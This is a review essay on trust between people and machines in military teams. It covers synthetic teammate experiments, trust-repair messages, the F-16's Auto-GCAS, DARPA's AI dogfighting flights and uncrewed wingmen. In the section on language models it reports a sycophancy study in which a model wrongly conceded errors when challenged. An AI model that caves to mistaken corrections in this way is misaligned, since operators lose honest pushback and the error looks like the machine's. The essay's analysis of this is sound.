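Researchers in Arizona tested what happens when software has to communicate as a member of a crew. Each crew of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator had to send each target's details to the pilot, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to tell the others whether the picture was good. They communicated by typed message, and none of them had all the information.

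The Air Force Research Laboratory built software to act as the pilot, using a framework that imitates human memory and attention. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared ten crews that had this software as pilot with ten that had a novice human and ten that had an experimenter. The experimenter knew the task well and followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for problems such as missed targets.

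| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Status updates offered | Questions about others' status, first and fifth missions | Repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 398 | 854 | 25.5 | 17.9, then 12.7 | 0.41 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 19.3 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 0.47 |
| Software | 293 | 608 | 14.9 | 5.5, then 5.8 | 0.71 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot scored about as well as those with a novice pilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the software flew worse than the novices, and its crews used their time at each target less efficiently. Their scores also fell between the first mission and the fifth, whereas crews with the experimenter improved over the first four.

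The scores somewhat overstate the software's performance. In four missions it stopped responding to its crew's messages, even clear and timely ones, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. That is defensible in a study of teamwork, but a real crew would have to cope with the failure.

Researchers call offering information unasked "pushing" and requesting it "pulling". Pushing saves a message, but the sender has to anticipate what someone else will need. Cooke and colleagues concluded that crews with the synthetic pilot pulled more than they pushed. Their published counts do not support this, because those crews offered more than twice as many status updates as they asked questions, and asked fewer questions than the all-human crews. It seems fairer to say that they communicated less overall and had to repeat their questions more often. In the all-human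 crews, questions became less frequent with practice, perhaps because people learned what their teammates would need. Questions did not become less frequent in the crews with the synthetic pilot, although they had less room to fall.

The link between pushing information and performance is also uncertain. Crews with the experimenter offered the most information and scored highest, but they also had the most skilled pilot. Crews with the software offered the least and still did no worse than crews with novices. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, crews that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower, possibly because a crew in trouble has more to discuss.

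Communication may matter most when the machine fails. In a later experiment with the same simulator, 22 crews flew with an experimenter who posed as an AI pilot and made planned mistakes, such as leaving a target before the photographer had finished. During these failures, the best crews volunteered information about 2.0 times a minute, up from 1.2 in normal flight, and the weakest about 1.5 times, up from 0.9. The best crews also asked about twice as many questions as usual. The link between communication and performance is partly circular, since the researchers ranked crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required communication.

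Believing that a teammate is a machine can change how people treat it. In the experiment with 20 all-human crews, half the navigators and photographers were led to believe that the pilot was software. They liked the pilot more than the others did and were keener to work with it again, though their crews scored no better. They also made 696 suggestions to teammates, against 511 in the other crews. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want to control automation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the people who had been misled said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the wording of the question may have given them the idea.

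In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues concluded from the main experiment that software could become a full teammate but needed to get better at working with a team. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this line of research, attributes the poorer coordination of teams with a software member to the software's failure to anticipate, especially when something unexpected happens.

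### Speaking to robots

Typing is impractical for a soldier on foot, so the Army has also studied speech. *SCOUT* (2024), by Stephanie Lukin and colleagues, describes 278 dialogues in which people used spoken instructions to have a robot in another location explore its surroundings. Researchers secretly played the robot's part to record how people would talk to a capable machine before anyone had built one. The recordings are useful for training and testing dialogue software, but they do not show whether talking to a robot improves trust.

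Spoken orders are often incomplete. "Go to the door" is clear to the person who says it, but if the robot's camera shows two doors, the robot has to ask which one or guess. Asking takes time and the soldier's attention, while a wrong guess could send the robot into the wrong room. A sensible rule is for the robot to ask when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and otherwise to announce its choice and carry on, so the soldier can object.

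How a robot phrases its messages may matter less than how busy the listener is. In an Army experiment, 32 people carried out a simulated cordon-and-search operation with a robot that used either a directive or a non-directive communication style. The amount of work they had to do affected their performance more than the robot's style did. Style had some effect on response times and workload, but this may be because people also received different feedback with each style.

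Soldiers may not use a machine even if they have trained on it and can talk about it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes gunnery exercises in which crews often reached the qualifying standard but reported low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, they did many tasks by hand. The technology was immature and completely new to them, so their caution may have been well calibrated. The researchers also analysed what crew members said to each other, which let them study trust without stopping an exercise to hand out questionnaires.

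### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Trust repair covers what a machine says or does after an error to restore justified trust. Most experiments have tested four kinds of message. Suppose a scouting drone fails to report an enemy soldier:

| Repair | What the drone might report | When it justifies more trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | It regrets missing the soldier. | Never by itself |
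| Explanation | Smoke blocked its camera. | When this is the true cause and the operator can recognise smoke next time |
| Denial | The soldier was outside the area it had orders to search. | When this is true |
| Promise | It will use its heat sensor in smoke from now on. | When the software has changed and the change works |

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), Esther Kox and colleagues tested explanations and expressions of regret in a task like a first-person shooter game. An artificial teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy, then explained the error, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, even though regret gave people no information about whether the software would detect the next enemy. Trust recovered more when the teammate also explained the error.

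Trust may be harder to repair among soldiers. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), by Kox and two colleagues, reports a similar experiment with civilian and military participants, who searched a house with advice from an agent that made one mistake. Among civilians, an apology helped trust recover, and trust fell less after the mistake if the agent had said that it was uncertain. Neither effect appeared in the military group, although both groups trusted the agent more overall when it communicated its uncertainty. Repairs tested on students and online volunteers may therefore not work in an army.

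The wider evidence is inconsistent. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, draw on a review of earlier experiments that found no repair strategy better than the others. Explanations worked less well after severe errors, and promises had no consistent effect of their own. Apologies tended to work better soon after the error. But Paul Robinette and colleagues found the opposite in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), an experiment in which 319 people followed a robot through a simulated office evacuation. Apologies and promises failed immediately after the robot's mistake but worked when the robot made them later, as it asked people to trust it again. Perhaps people had forgotten the early apology by the time they had to decide whether to follow the robot, or needed a reason to trust it at that moment.

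In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four messages with a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. None of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three had similar effects.

That failure may be a good thing. Suppose a drone has detected 19 hidden soldiers out of 19 and then misses one. A simple way to estimate its detection rate is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, so that a short run of successes does not give an estimate of 100 per cent. The estimate falls from 95 to 91 per cent after the miss, and to 83 per cent if the drone also misses the next two soldiers. An apology does not change the drone's record, so an apology that fully restores the operator's trust produces over-trust.

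Designers can argue that people often overreact to an error. If an operator starts treating a drone as though it misses half of all soldiers when it actually misses far fewer, even an apology that raises trust would bring that trust closer to the drone's real reliability. But an apology has the same wording whether the operator's trust has fallen too far or not far enough. A record of the drone's past results would be safer because it would correct both mistakes. An explanation can work even better if it names a condition the operator can see, such as smoke, because the operator then has a reason to trust the drone less in smoke but not in clear air.

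People can also gradually regain trust in a robot by watching it complete tasks successfully. Trust recovered slowly in the Army Research Laboratory's test of robots that made mistakes, but successful work gives people real evidence of what the robot can do.

### Aiming for sufficient trust

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should start managing trust before an error occurs. They propose aiming for enough trust for the task at hand, a level that changes during a mission. Soldiers may trust a slow ground robot enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it move among civilians. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust in the robot.

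Before a mission, team members would complete a short trust survey, learn how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail, and agree on when a person should take control. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override the robot, how close they stand to it and where they look. Each robot would keep one estimate of how far its teammates trust it and another of how far it should rely on them. The robot might explain itself or hand over control if human trust fell too low, or warn people about its limits if trust rose too high. After the mission, the team would compare the estimates with what happened and simulate whether other choices would have worked better.

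Researchers have tested only a small part of this plan. Webb, Hunt and colleagues had 22 participants each work with two mobile robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and tracked everyone's movements. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication with the robots. The change in participants' trust was correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant, left without help during the interruption, said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." But a correlation among 22 people does not show that movement can be used to measure trust in a firefight, where people may move out of step with a robot because they are under fire. Nor has anyone shown that the full cycle of measurement and response makes a team more successful.

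The idea of sufficient trust also carries a risk. If the mission demands high trust, a system designed to supply it might persuade people to trust a robot that is not up to the job. Webb and Hunt reduce this risk by including ways to lower trust and by letting people take control. A team would still need an independent measure of the robot's performance to choose between these responses:

| Robot's performance | Person's trust | Better response |
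|---|---|---|
| Good enough for the task | Too low for the task | Show evidence of the robot's performance |
| Not good enough | Too low for the task | Take control or give the robot an easier task |
| Not good enough | High enough for the task | Warn the person and take control |

In the middle row, trust is lower than the mission requires, but it may accurately reflect what the robot can do, so trying to repair it would be a mistake.

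### Models of learning together

Trust and performance both change as people and machines learn about each other. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this process. It tracks the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust and workload, and the authority the person delegates to the AI. Feedback from each side helps the other to learn. With the values that Maathuis and Cools chose, the rule for delegation is

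change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment at 0.35. The shared awareness and uncertainty terms cancel out, so trust alone makes the AI's authority grow. The AI's competence affects its authority only indirectly, which is a weakness because a person who over-trusts a poor system will give it more authority under this rule.

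The test case was a planned cyber attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The human and the AI had to judge whether the harm to civilians, such as disrupted hospital communications, would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Learning improved the balance at first, but then trust collapsed and the AI lost authority. The balance was favourable for only 44 per cent of the mission window, so the simulation's recommendation was to delay, change or abandon the attack.

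Maathuis and Cools's model involved no human participants, so its results, like those from Kalluri's simulated teams, show only what its rules imply. At least one of those rules looks wrong, because they intend delegation to reduce workload, but in their published formula workload falls fastest when the person does everything manually.

Studies with people provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment in which people and a robot practised simulated search and rescue with structured exercises for learning about each other. The exercises improved people's understanding of the robot, but better understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

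### What language models change

The synthetic pilot could not process the full range of ordinary English, so the researchers gave its human teammates a template for their messages. A modern language model would largely remove that restriction. An operator could say that the jammer is gone, ask why the truck is taking the ridge road, and add a new deadline, all in one sentence. Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated a similar exchange in *COA-GPT* (2024), a system that uses a language model to draft battle plans and revise them in response to a commander's comments. They tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where it produced its first plans within seconds.

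A model that understands language but only answers messages still will not warn a photographer that the aircraft is about to leave the target. To provide such warnings, designers have to connect it to live data and decide when it should interrupt, and it could easily interrupt too often. Better language also makes the machine seem more like a colleague, which may lead people to expect it to fly better as well as converse better.

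A model may also accept correction too readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models whether they were sure of their answers. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. An operator who removes a constraint by mistake needs a machine that will point out contrary evidence. If the machine apologized instead, the operator's error would look like the machine's.

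Models also perform worse in long conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when users gave instructions in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Military operators will often give instructions this way because they learn things in pieces. Models have improved greatly since both studies, so these figures no longer describe the best ones, but a military buyer could run the same tests on any new model.

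Designers can also keep the plan's constraints in a list the operator can see, rather than only in the conversation. A language model could translate the operator's words into a change to the list, and conventional planning software could then calculate the route from it. If the model mistakenly removed the battery limit instead of the jammer, the operator would see the error before the truck moved. Pilots read clearances back to air traffic controllers for the same reason.

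## What made pilots trust machines in flight

Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulations, often on students. Fighter pilots have had to decide whether to trust automation in real aircraft. The best-documented case is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), software that takes the controls away from the pilot. Pilots put up "fierce resistance" when the Air Force developed it, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, but they now generally accept it. Two newer efforts, AI that flies dogfights and uncrewed jets that accompany a fighter into combat, require much more trust, and there is much less evidence about how pilots come to trust them.

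### Software that takes the controls

Auto-GCAS prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

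Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the software works:

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the ground ahead.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a crash is imminent.
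5. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last second, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

Pilots can override the software's recovery manoeuvre or switch the system off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on. Lockheed Martin describes a case in which a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre in training. The software rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

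Development took 30 years, and pilots' distrust was only one reason. Work began in 1984 on an experimental F-16. The first version measured height by radar and worked only in limited flight conditions. Engineers added the terrain map in the early 1990s. By 1996 the Air Force had no money left for the project, and the team found a partner in Sweden. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon study found that ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of crashes into the ground, and that fighter units could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

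Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force also thought good pilots would not need the software, because flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore promoted it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety, partly because combat systems tend to get money first.

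### The nuisance budget

The engineers followed three rules, in order of priority. The system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions with the ground. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but it ranked last because an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. A pilot who had been through that might switch the system off, and it could then no longer prevent a crash.

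To follow the second rule, the engineers had to find out when pilots stop regarding a pull-up as unwanted. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which helped the engineers tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these engineers used time, which makes sense because a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive.

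Pilots accepted a hard pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this window the nuisance budget. Some invented times show how it works for a jet that is diving towards a ridge:

| Seconds into the dive | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Latest useful warning, if the pilot takes 2 seconds to react |
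| 5.5 | Earliest automatic pull-up that the pilot would accept |
| 6.1 | Automatic pull-up begins, with 0.9 seconds to spare for errors |
| 7.0 | Last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ridge |
| 10.0 | Impact if nobody acts |

Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to reliably start a proper recovery. A warning would therefore have to sound by 5.0 seconds, half a second before the pilot would accept a pull-up. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the software has to fly the recovery itself.

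Their conclusion depends on pilots disliking an early warning as much as an early automatic takeover. A tone in the headset is much less intrusive than a 5 g pull-up, so pilots might tolerate a warning that came slightly too soon. But a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and pilots had already been turning off ground-warning systems that sounded too often.

The budget also limits how inaccurate the system can be. The map, the sensors and the software's model of the pull-up all contain small errors, so the software has to act early enough to allow for them. In the example, the engineers allow 0.9 seconds, and the pull-up still begins inside the window. If a less accurate map raised the allowance to 1.8 seconds, the software would have to pull up at 5.2 seconds, which pilots would consider a nuisance, and the engineers would need a better map. The engineers could therefore use their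 measurements of what pilots would accept to set how accurate the system had to be.

### What the test pilots said

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing. Engineers had designed it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the ground collisions that had happened in the past.

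The other two reasons were a visual cue and a familiar manoeuvre. Two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, move in from the sides of the head-up display as the danger grows and meet when the pull-up is due. Pilots said this cue helped them anticipate what the system would do. They knew the manoeuvre because they train to avoid hitting the ground by levelling the wings and pulling up hard.

Koltai and colleagues report that eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was. A diagonal line showed where the two matched. The pilots started below the line, meaning they under-trusted the system, and moved close to it as they gained experience, though they stayed slightly below. Both ratings were the pilots' own opinions, so the graph shows that their trust came close to matching what they believed about the system, which is calibrated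 trust only if those beliefs were right.

The pilots described their remaining caution as "healthy skepticism" and said it was part of their training. The engineers also ended slightly below the line. They said they trusted the system only after tests had shown that it worked, partly because they felt responsible for the test pilots' lives.

Almost two-thirds of the pilots would accept automation that did the whole job and then told them what it had done. Pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS would accept the least automation. Experience may have made the others more willing to accept it, but pilots who already liked the system may also have spent longer on the programme.

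Other people's opinions affected pilots' trust before they had any experience of their own. Pilots said that respect for the team that built the system had increased their trust in it before they flew with it, and that they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Some of what they heard was wrong, including a rumour that blamed Auto-GCAS for failing to prevent crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system.

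Several pilots also said that Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues but did not mention any benefit to themselves. A pilot can trust the software completely and still see no reason to use it. Such a pilot would need better evidence about how often skilled pilots crash, rather than about the software.

Koltai and colleagues caution that people who helped develop a system may be biased in its favour, and that interviews cannot establish what caused the pilots' trust. Pilots in ordinary squadrons, who did not help develop the system, are a better test.

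### From test pilots to squadrons

In a later online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation. Trust was associated with broadly the same factors as in other research on automation, including the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

Most of these pilots had never seen Auto-GCAS do anything, which is still useful evidence about the second rule. A pilot who has flown 200 times without an unwanted pull-up can be fairly confident that such pull-ups occur on fewer than about 1.5 per cent of flights. But those flights give no evidence about whether the system would work in an emergency, so the pilot has to judge that from test results, colleagues' stories and recordings of other pilots' narrow escapes.

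The Air Force also paid for a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust developed, which Wright-Patterson Air Force Base announced in *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Nhut Ho and colleagues published the first year's results in 2017. F-16 pilots generally trusted the system, partly because of its record of saving lives. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation. Such damage would have given pilots a reason to switch the system off even if they trusted it.

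Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on the system's design. They may be right, and this protects their trust in the software, but if a sensor is broken, a pilot heading for a mountain needs to distrust the whole system on that flight.

The number of lives saved has grown steadily. The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. In the first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared in 2017, list four confirmed saves. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, one of them flown by a pilot who became disoriented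 over Alaska in 2020. Since the F-22 has one seat, these would bring Lockheed Martin's count to 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

Counting an event as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The saves are still much better evidence than a trust score, because they show what the system did when pilots needed it.

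Success may also encourage over-trust. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying lower with it. In a separate 2017 study, Lyons and colleagues found that novice F-16 pilots trusted the system about as much as experienced ones but showed more potential for complacency. Pilots who fly lower because they expect the software to save them lose some of the safety it provides, and may have one of the small share of crashes it cannot prevent.

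### Which features earned the trust

The interviews cannot show how much each of the four features contributed to pilots' trust, because the same aircraft had all four. Nobody compared pilots who had the chevrons with pilots who did not, or tested an equally effective but unfamiliar manoeuvre. Other evidence supports some of these explanations more than others.

Of the reasons pilots trusted these systems, the lack of false alarms has the most support. Test pilots put it first, pilots had switched off earlier systems that gave false alarms, and squadron pilots can see on every flight whether the system gives any. Reliability in an emergency probably matters nearly as much, and the field study suggests that news of saves helped convince pilots of it. The two reasons are hard to separate, since a false alarm is a kind of unreliability.

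The familiar manoeuvre plausibly helped pilots trust the system, but the evidence is almost entirely what the test pilots said. Familiarity may matter because a pilot who recognises the pull-up knows at once that the aircraft is recovering and not malfunctioning. Pilots may also have trusted the manoeuvre simply because the engineers chose one that works, which is why pilots already used it.

The evidence for the head-up cue is the most mixed. Some pilots liked it because they could see a pull-up coming and recover on their own first. Others worried that pilots would use it to judge how close to the ground they could fly, and the field study also found that it might change how pilots flew. Developmental test pilots, who work on a system while engineers are still building it, typically wanted the cue off by default, while operational test pilots, who assess how a system will work in service,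 typically wanted it on. The cue is unlikely to have made up for frequent false alarms, since in the Army's robot experiments showing more of a machine's reasoning did not offset its errors.

Auto-GCAS's job is also unusually easy for a pilot to judge. Pilots never want to hit the ground, and the software always responds with the same manoeuvre and returns control within seconds. In a dogfight, two good pilots could disagree about the right move, and software has to keep control for much longer.

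### Dogfights with a safety pilot on board

DARPA chose dogfights, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft, for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the aim as having AI fly the aircraft while the pilot manages the wider battle. The pilot must therefore trust the AI enough to stop watching it. In August 2020 one of the competing AI agents defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. This showed that the software could fight, but not that a pilot would feel safe in an aircraft it was flying.

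Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that measured pilots' physiological responses. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes how the contractor SoarTech modeled pilots' trust using such data and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

In December 2022 the programme moved its software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Four teams flew their algorithms against simulated opponents, and the results differed somewhat from those in simulation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within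 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart. Officials did not tell DefenseScoop who won.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This is a good result, especially as the pilots were risking their own lives, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight and none had needed an intervention, the true rate of interventions could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so they did not all test the same system.

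The fact that pilots didn't use the safety switch is also an ambiguous measure of trust. They may have trusted the AI, or they may have trusted the switch, the planned distances between the aircraft and the gradual build-up. A pilot who can end the experiment at any moment needs less trust than one who depends on the AI in combat.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024. After about an hour in the air, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, the Associated Press reported. His flight shows how persuasive first-hand experience can be. But it involved no decision about whether a real target was hostile, so it provided little evidence of how well the AI would decide whether to launch weapons.

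DARPA has published much more about the flying than about the trust. It held a major trust test in simulators in January 2023 and planned X-62A flights for later that year to calibrate pilots' trust, but it does not appear to have released detailed results from either. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis from Iowa, examines the related question of where pilots direct their attention when an AI is flying.

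In January 2026, Smith and Schnell published a fuller result in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. Their work, which DARPA partly funded through the programme, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the AI and doing other tasks. Participants flew in a real aircraft during combat manoeuvres while the researchers tracked their gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. With the attention system, participants did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

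The experiment only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft. This is a sensible way to study attention safely, but it makes the rise in trust hard to interpret, because an AI that isn't really flying has no combat record to compare that trust with. The improvements in performance and workload are more convincing, because a pilot who knows when to look at the AI has more time for everything else.

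Trust can also change over a much longer period than one experiment. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that models which list the causes of trust are too static, because people's trust changes with conditions, and so does the level of trust they need before they will let the aircraft act. A crew might let the autopilot fly in calm air but take over in a storm, even if their opinion of it had not changed.

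DARPA has since started another programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the programme was testing AI in modified F-16s with a human supervising. These flights could eventually provide the long record that the X-62A dogfights lacked, if the researchers measure trust as well as performance.

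### What pilots expect from an uncrewed wingman

With collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the pilot is no longer aboard the aircraft the AI is flying. This removes one reason for distrust, since a mistake is less likely to kill the pilot. But the pilot can also no longer feel how the aircraft is moving or take the stick.

Well before the Air Force ordered these jets, researchers interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about two future technologies, an autonomous wingman and a system to prevent collisions between aircraft. The pilots worried that the technology would interfere with their mission, the same concern behind the second rule of Auto-GCAS. They wanted to know what the machine was going to do and what its limits were. They also doubted that it could adapt to a changing fight, feared that an enemy might hack it, and expected it to add to their workload.

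The pilots interviewed also saw the advantage of moving risk from themselves to an uncrewed aircraft, and many had a good opinion of Auto-GCAS. Their opinion of Auto-GCAS suggests that one successful system can make pilots more willing to try another. But its good record of avoiding the ground is not evidence that different software can choose a target, and pilots who trusted an uncrewed wingman on that record alone would be trusting it too much.

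People's opinions of an aircraft that does not yet exist only roughly predict how they will treat it. The Air Force can now observe this treatment more directly because it has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported in December that the Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to direct them first. Both designs have flown alongside the F-35 in tests. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, described the F-22 pilot in the October flight with an FQ-44 as an airborne "quarterback".

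### Practice in simulators and exercises

Kendall, now out of office, argued in July 2026 that pilots would come to trust the new jets through simulations and training exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In September the Air Force was preparing to bring the jets to their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, which Trevithick (2026) described in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* as a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft.

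Test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS rose as they flew with it, which supports Kendall's view. The fighter pilots in the experiment with one faulty drone among four also seemed able to judge each drone on its own record. An exercise adds conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as crowded radio channels, bad weather and other units with their own plans.

Practice builds justified trust only if the practice drone behaves like the real one. DARPA's team found differences when it moved its dogfighting software from the simulator to the X-62A, and a pilot who had trained only in the simulator would not have known about them. Instructors can reduce this problem by updating the simulator after each set of real flights. They can also make the simulated drone fail on purpose. Otherwise, if a drone fails on one flight in 200, a pilot who makes 20 practice flights has about a 90 per cent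 chance of never seeing a failure.

In Scielzo and Lin's experiment with four simulated drones, participants' trust depended heavily on how accurate the system was early in each mission, but seemed to start over in the next one. A month of good exercises would probably affect pilots' trust on the first day of a war more than this result suggests. The participants had learned that the system could be good in one mission and bad in the next, whereas pilots who fly with a consistent drone for months have more reason to carry their trust forward.

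The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that the air force only has to wait for younger pilots who trust automation more. Several Auto-GCAS test pilots expected the "Nintendo" generation to accept it more easily. But the military pilots in Scielzo and Lin's study, who were about 17 years older on average than the non-pilots, scored higher on general willingness to trust technology (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5). The two groups differed in much more than age, so the comparison shows only that age is a poor guide to trust.

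### Too much data for one pilot

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a training conference about an obstacle besides a lack of trust. He said that operators already face a "massive cognitive load", and that the Air Force will "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick notes that the Air Force has not made clear how many drones one pilot will direct. Past suggestions range from three to eight.

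A simple calculation shows why the number matters. The share of a pilot's time that the drones take up is

share of time = number of drones × seconds per decision ÷ seconds between decisions for each drone

Suppose each drone needs a decision every 40 seconds, and the pilot takes eight seconds to check the facts and decide. Three drones would take up 60 per cent of the pilot's time, five would take up all of it, and eight would need 160 per cent. Even three could be too many at times, because several drones may need a decision at once while the pilot is also flying a fighter.

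The pilot could direct eight drones by accepting each recommendation in two seconds without checking it, which would take only 40 per cent of the time. This would look like trust to an observer, even if the pilot was only short of time.

Scielzo and Lin's results give limited support to this concern. In one of their four missions, participants who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer targets correctly. They found no such link in the other missions, and suggest that the extra task, avoiding hostile fishing boats, may not have been demanding enough. The mission with the link also began with bad recommendations, which may have made it feel harder to participants.

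Cropsey's solution is to make a complex battle simple for the user. He compared this to a mobile phone, which contains complicated electronics but responds to a touch. The comparison works well for tasks such as moving a drone to a new position, but less well for decisions about whom to attack, because a simple display may hide the one fact that would have shown the pilot that the target was wrong. The Auto-GCAS engineers could remove most of the information because they had also taken the decision away from the pilot.

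Drones that need fewer decisions from the pilot would help more than a better display. If each drone handled its own routine choices and contacted the pilot every two minutes instead of every 40 seconds, eight drones would take up about 53 per cent of the pilot's time, at eight seconds per decision. But the pilot would then have to trust the drones to recognise which choices are routine. Cropsey wants to find mistakes in virtual trials before putting people at risk. Such trials could also measure how many drones a pilot can direct before the pilot stops checking.

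### A weapon that keeps learning

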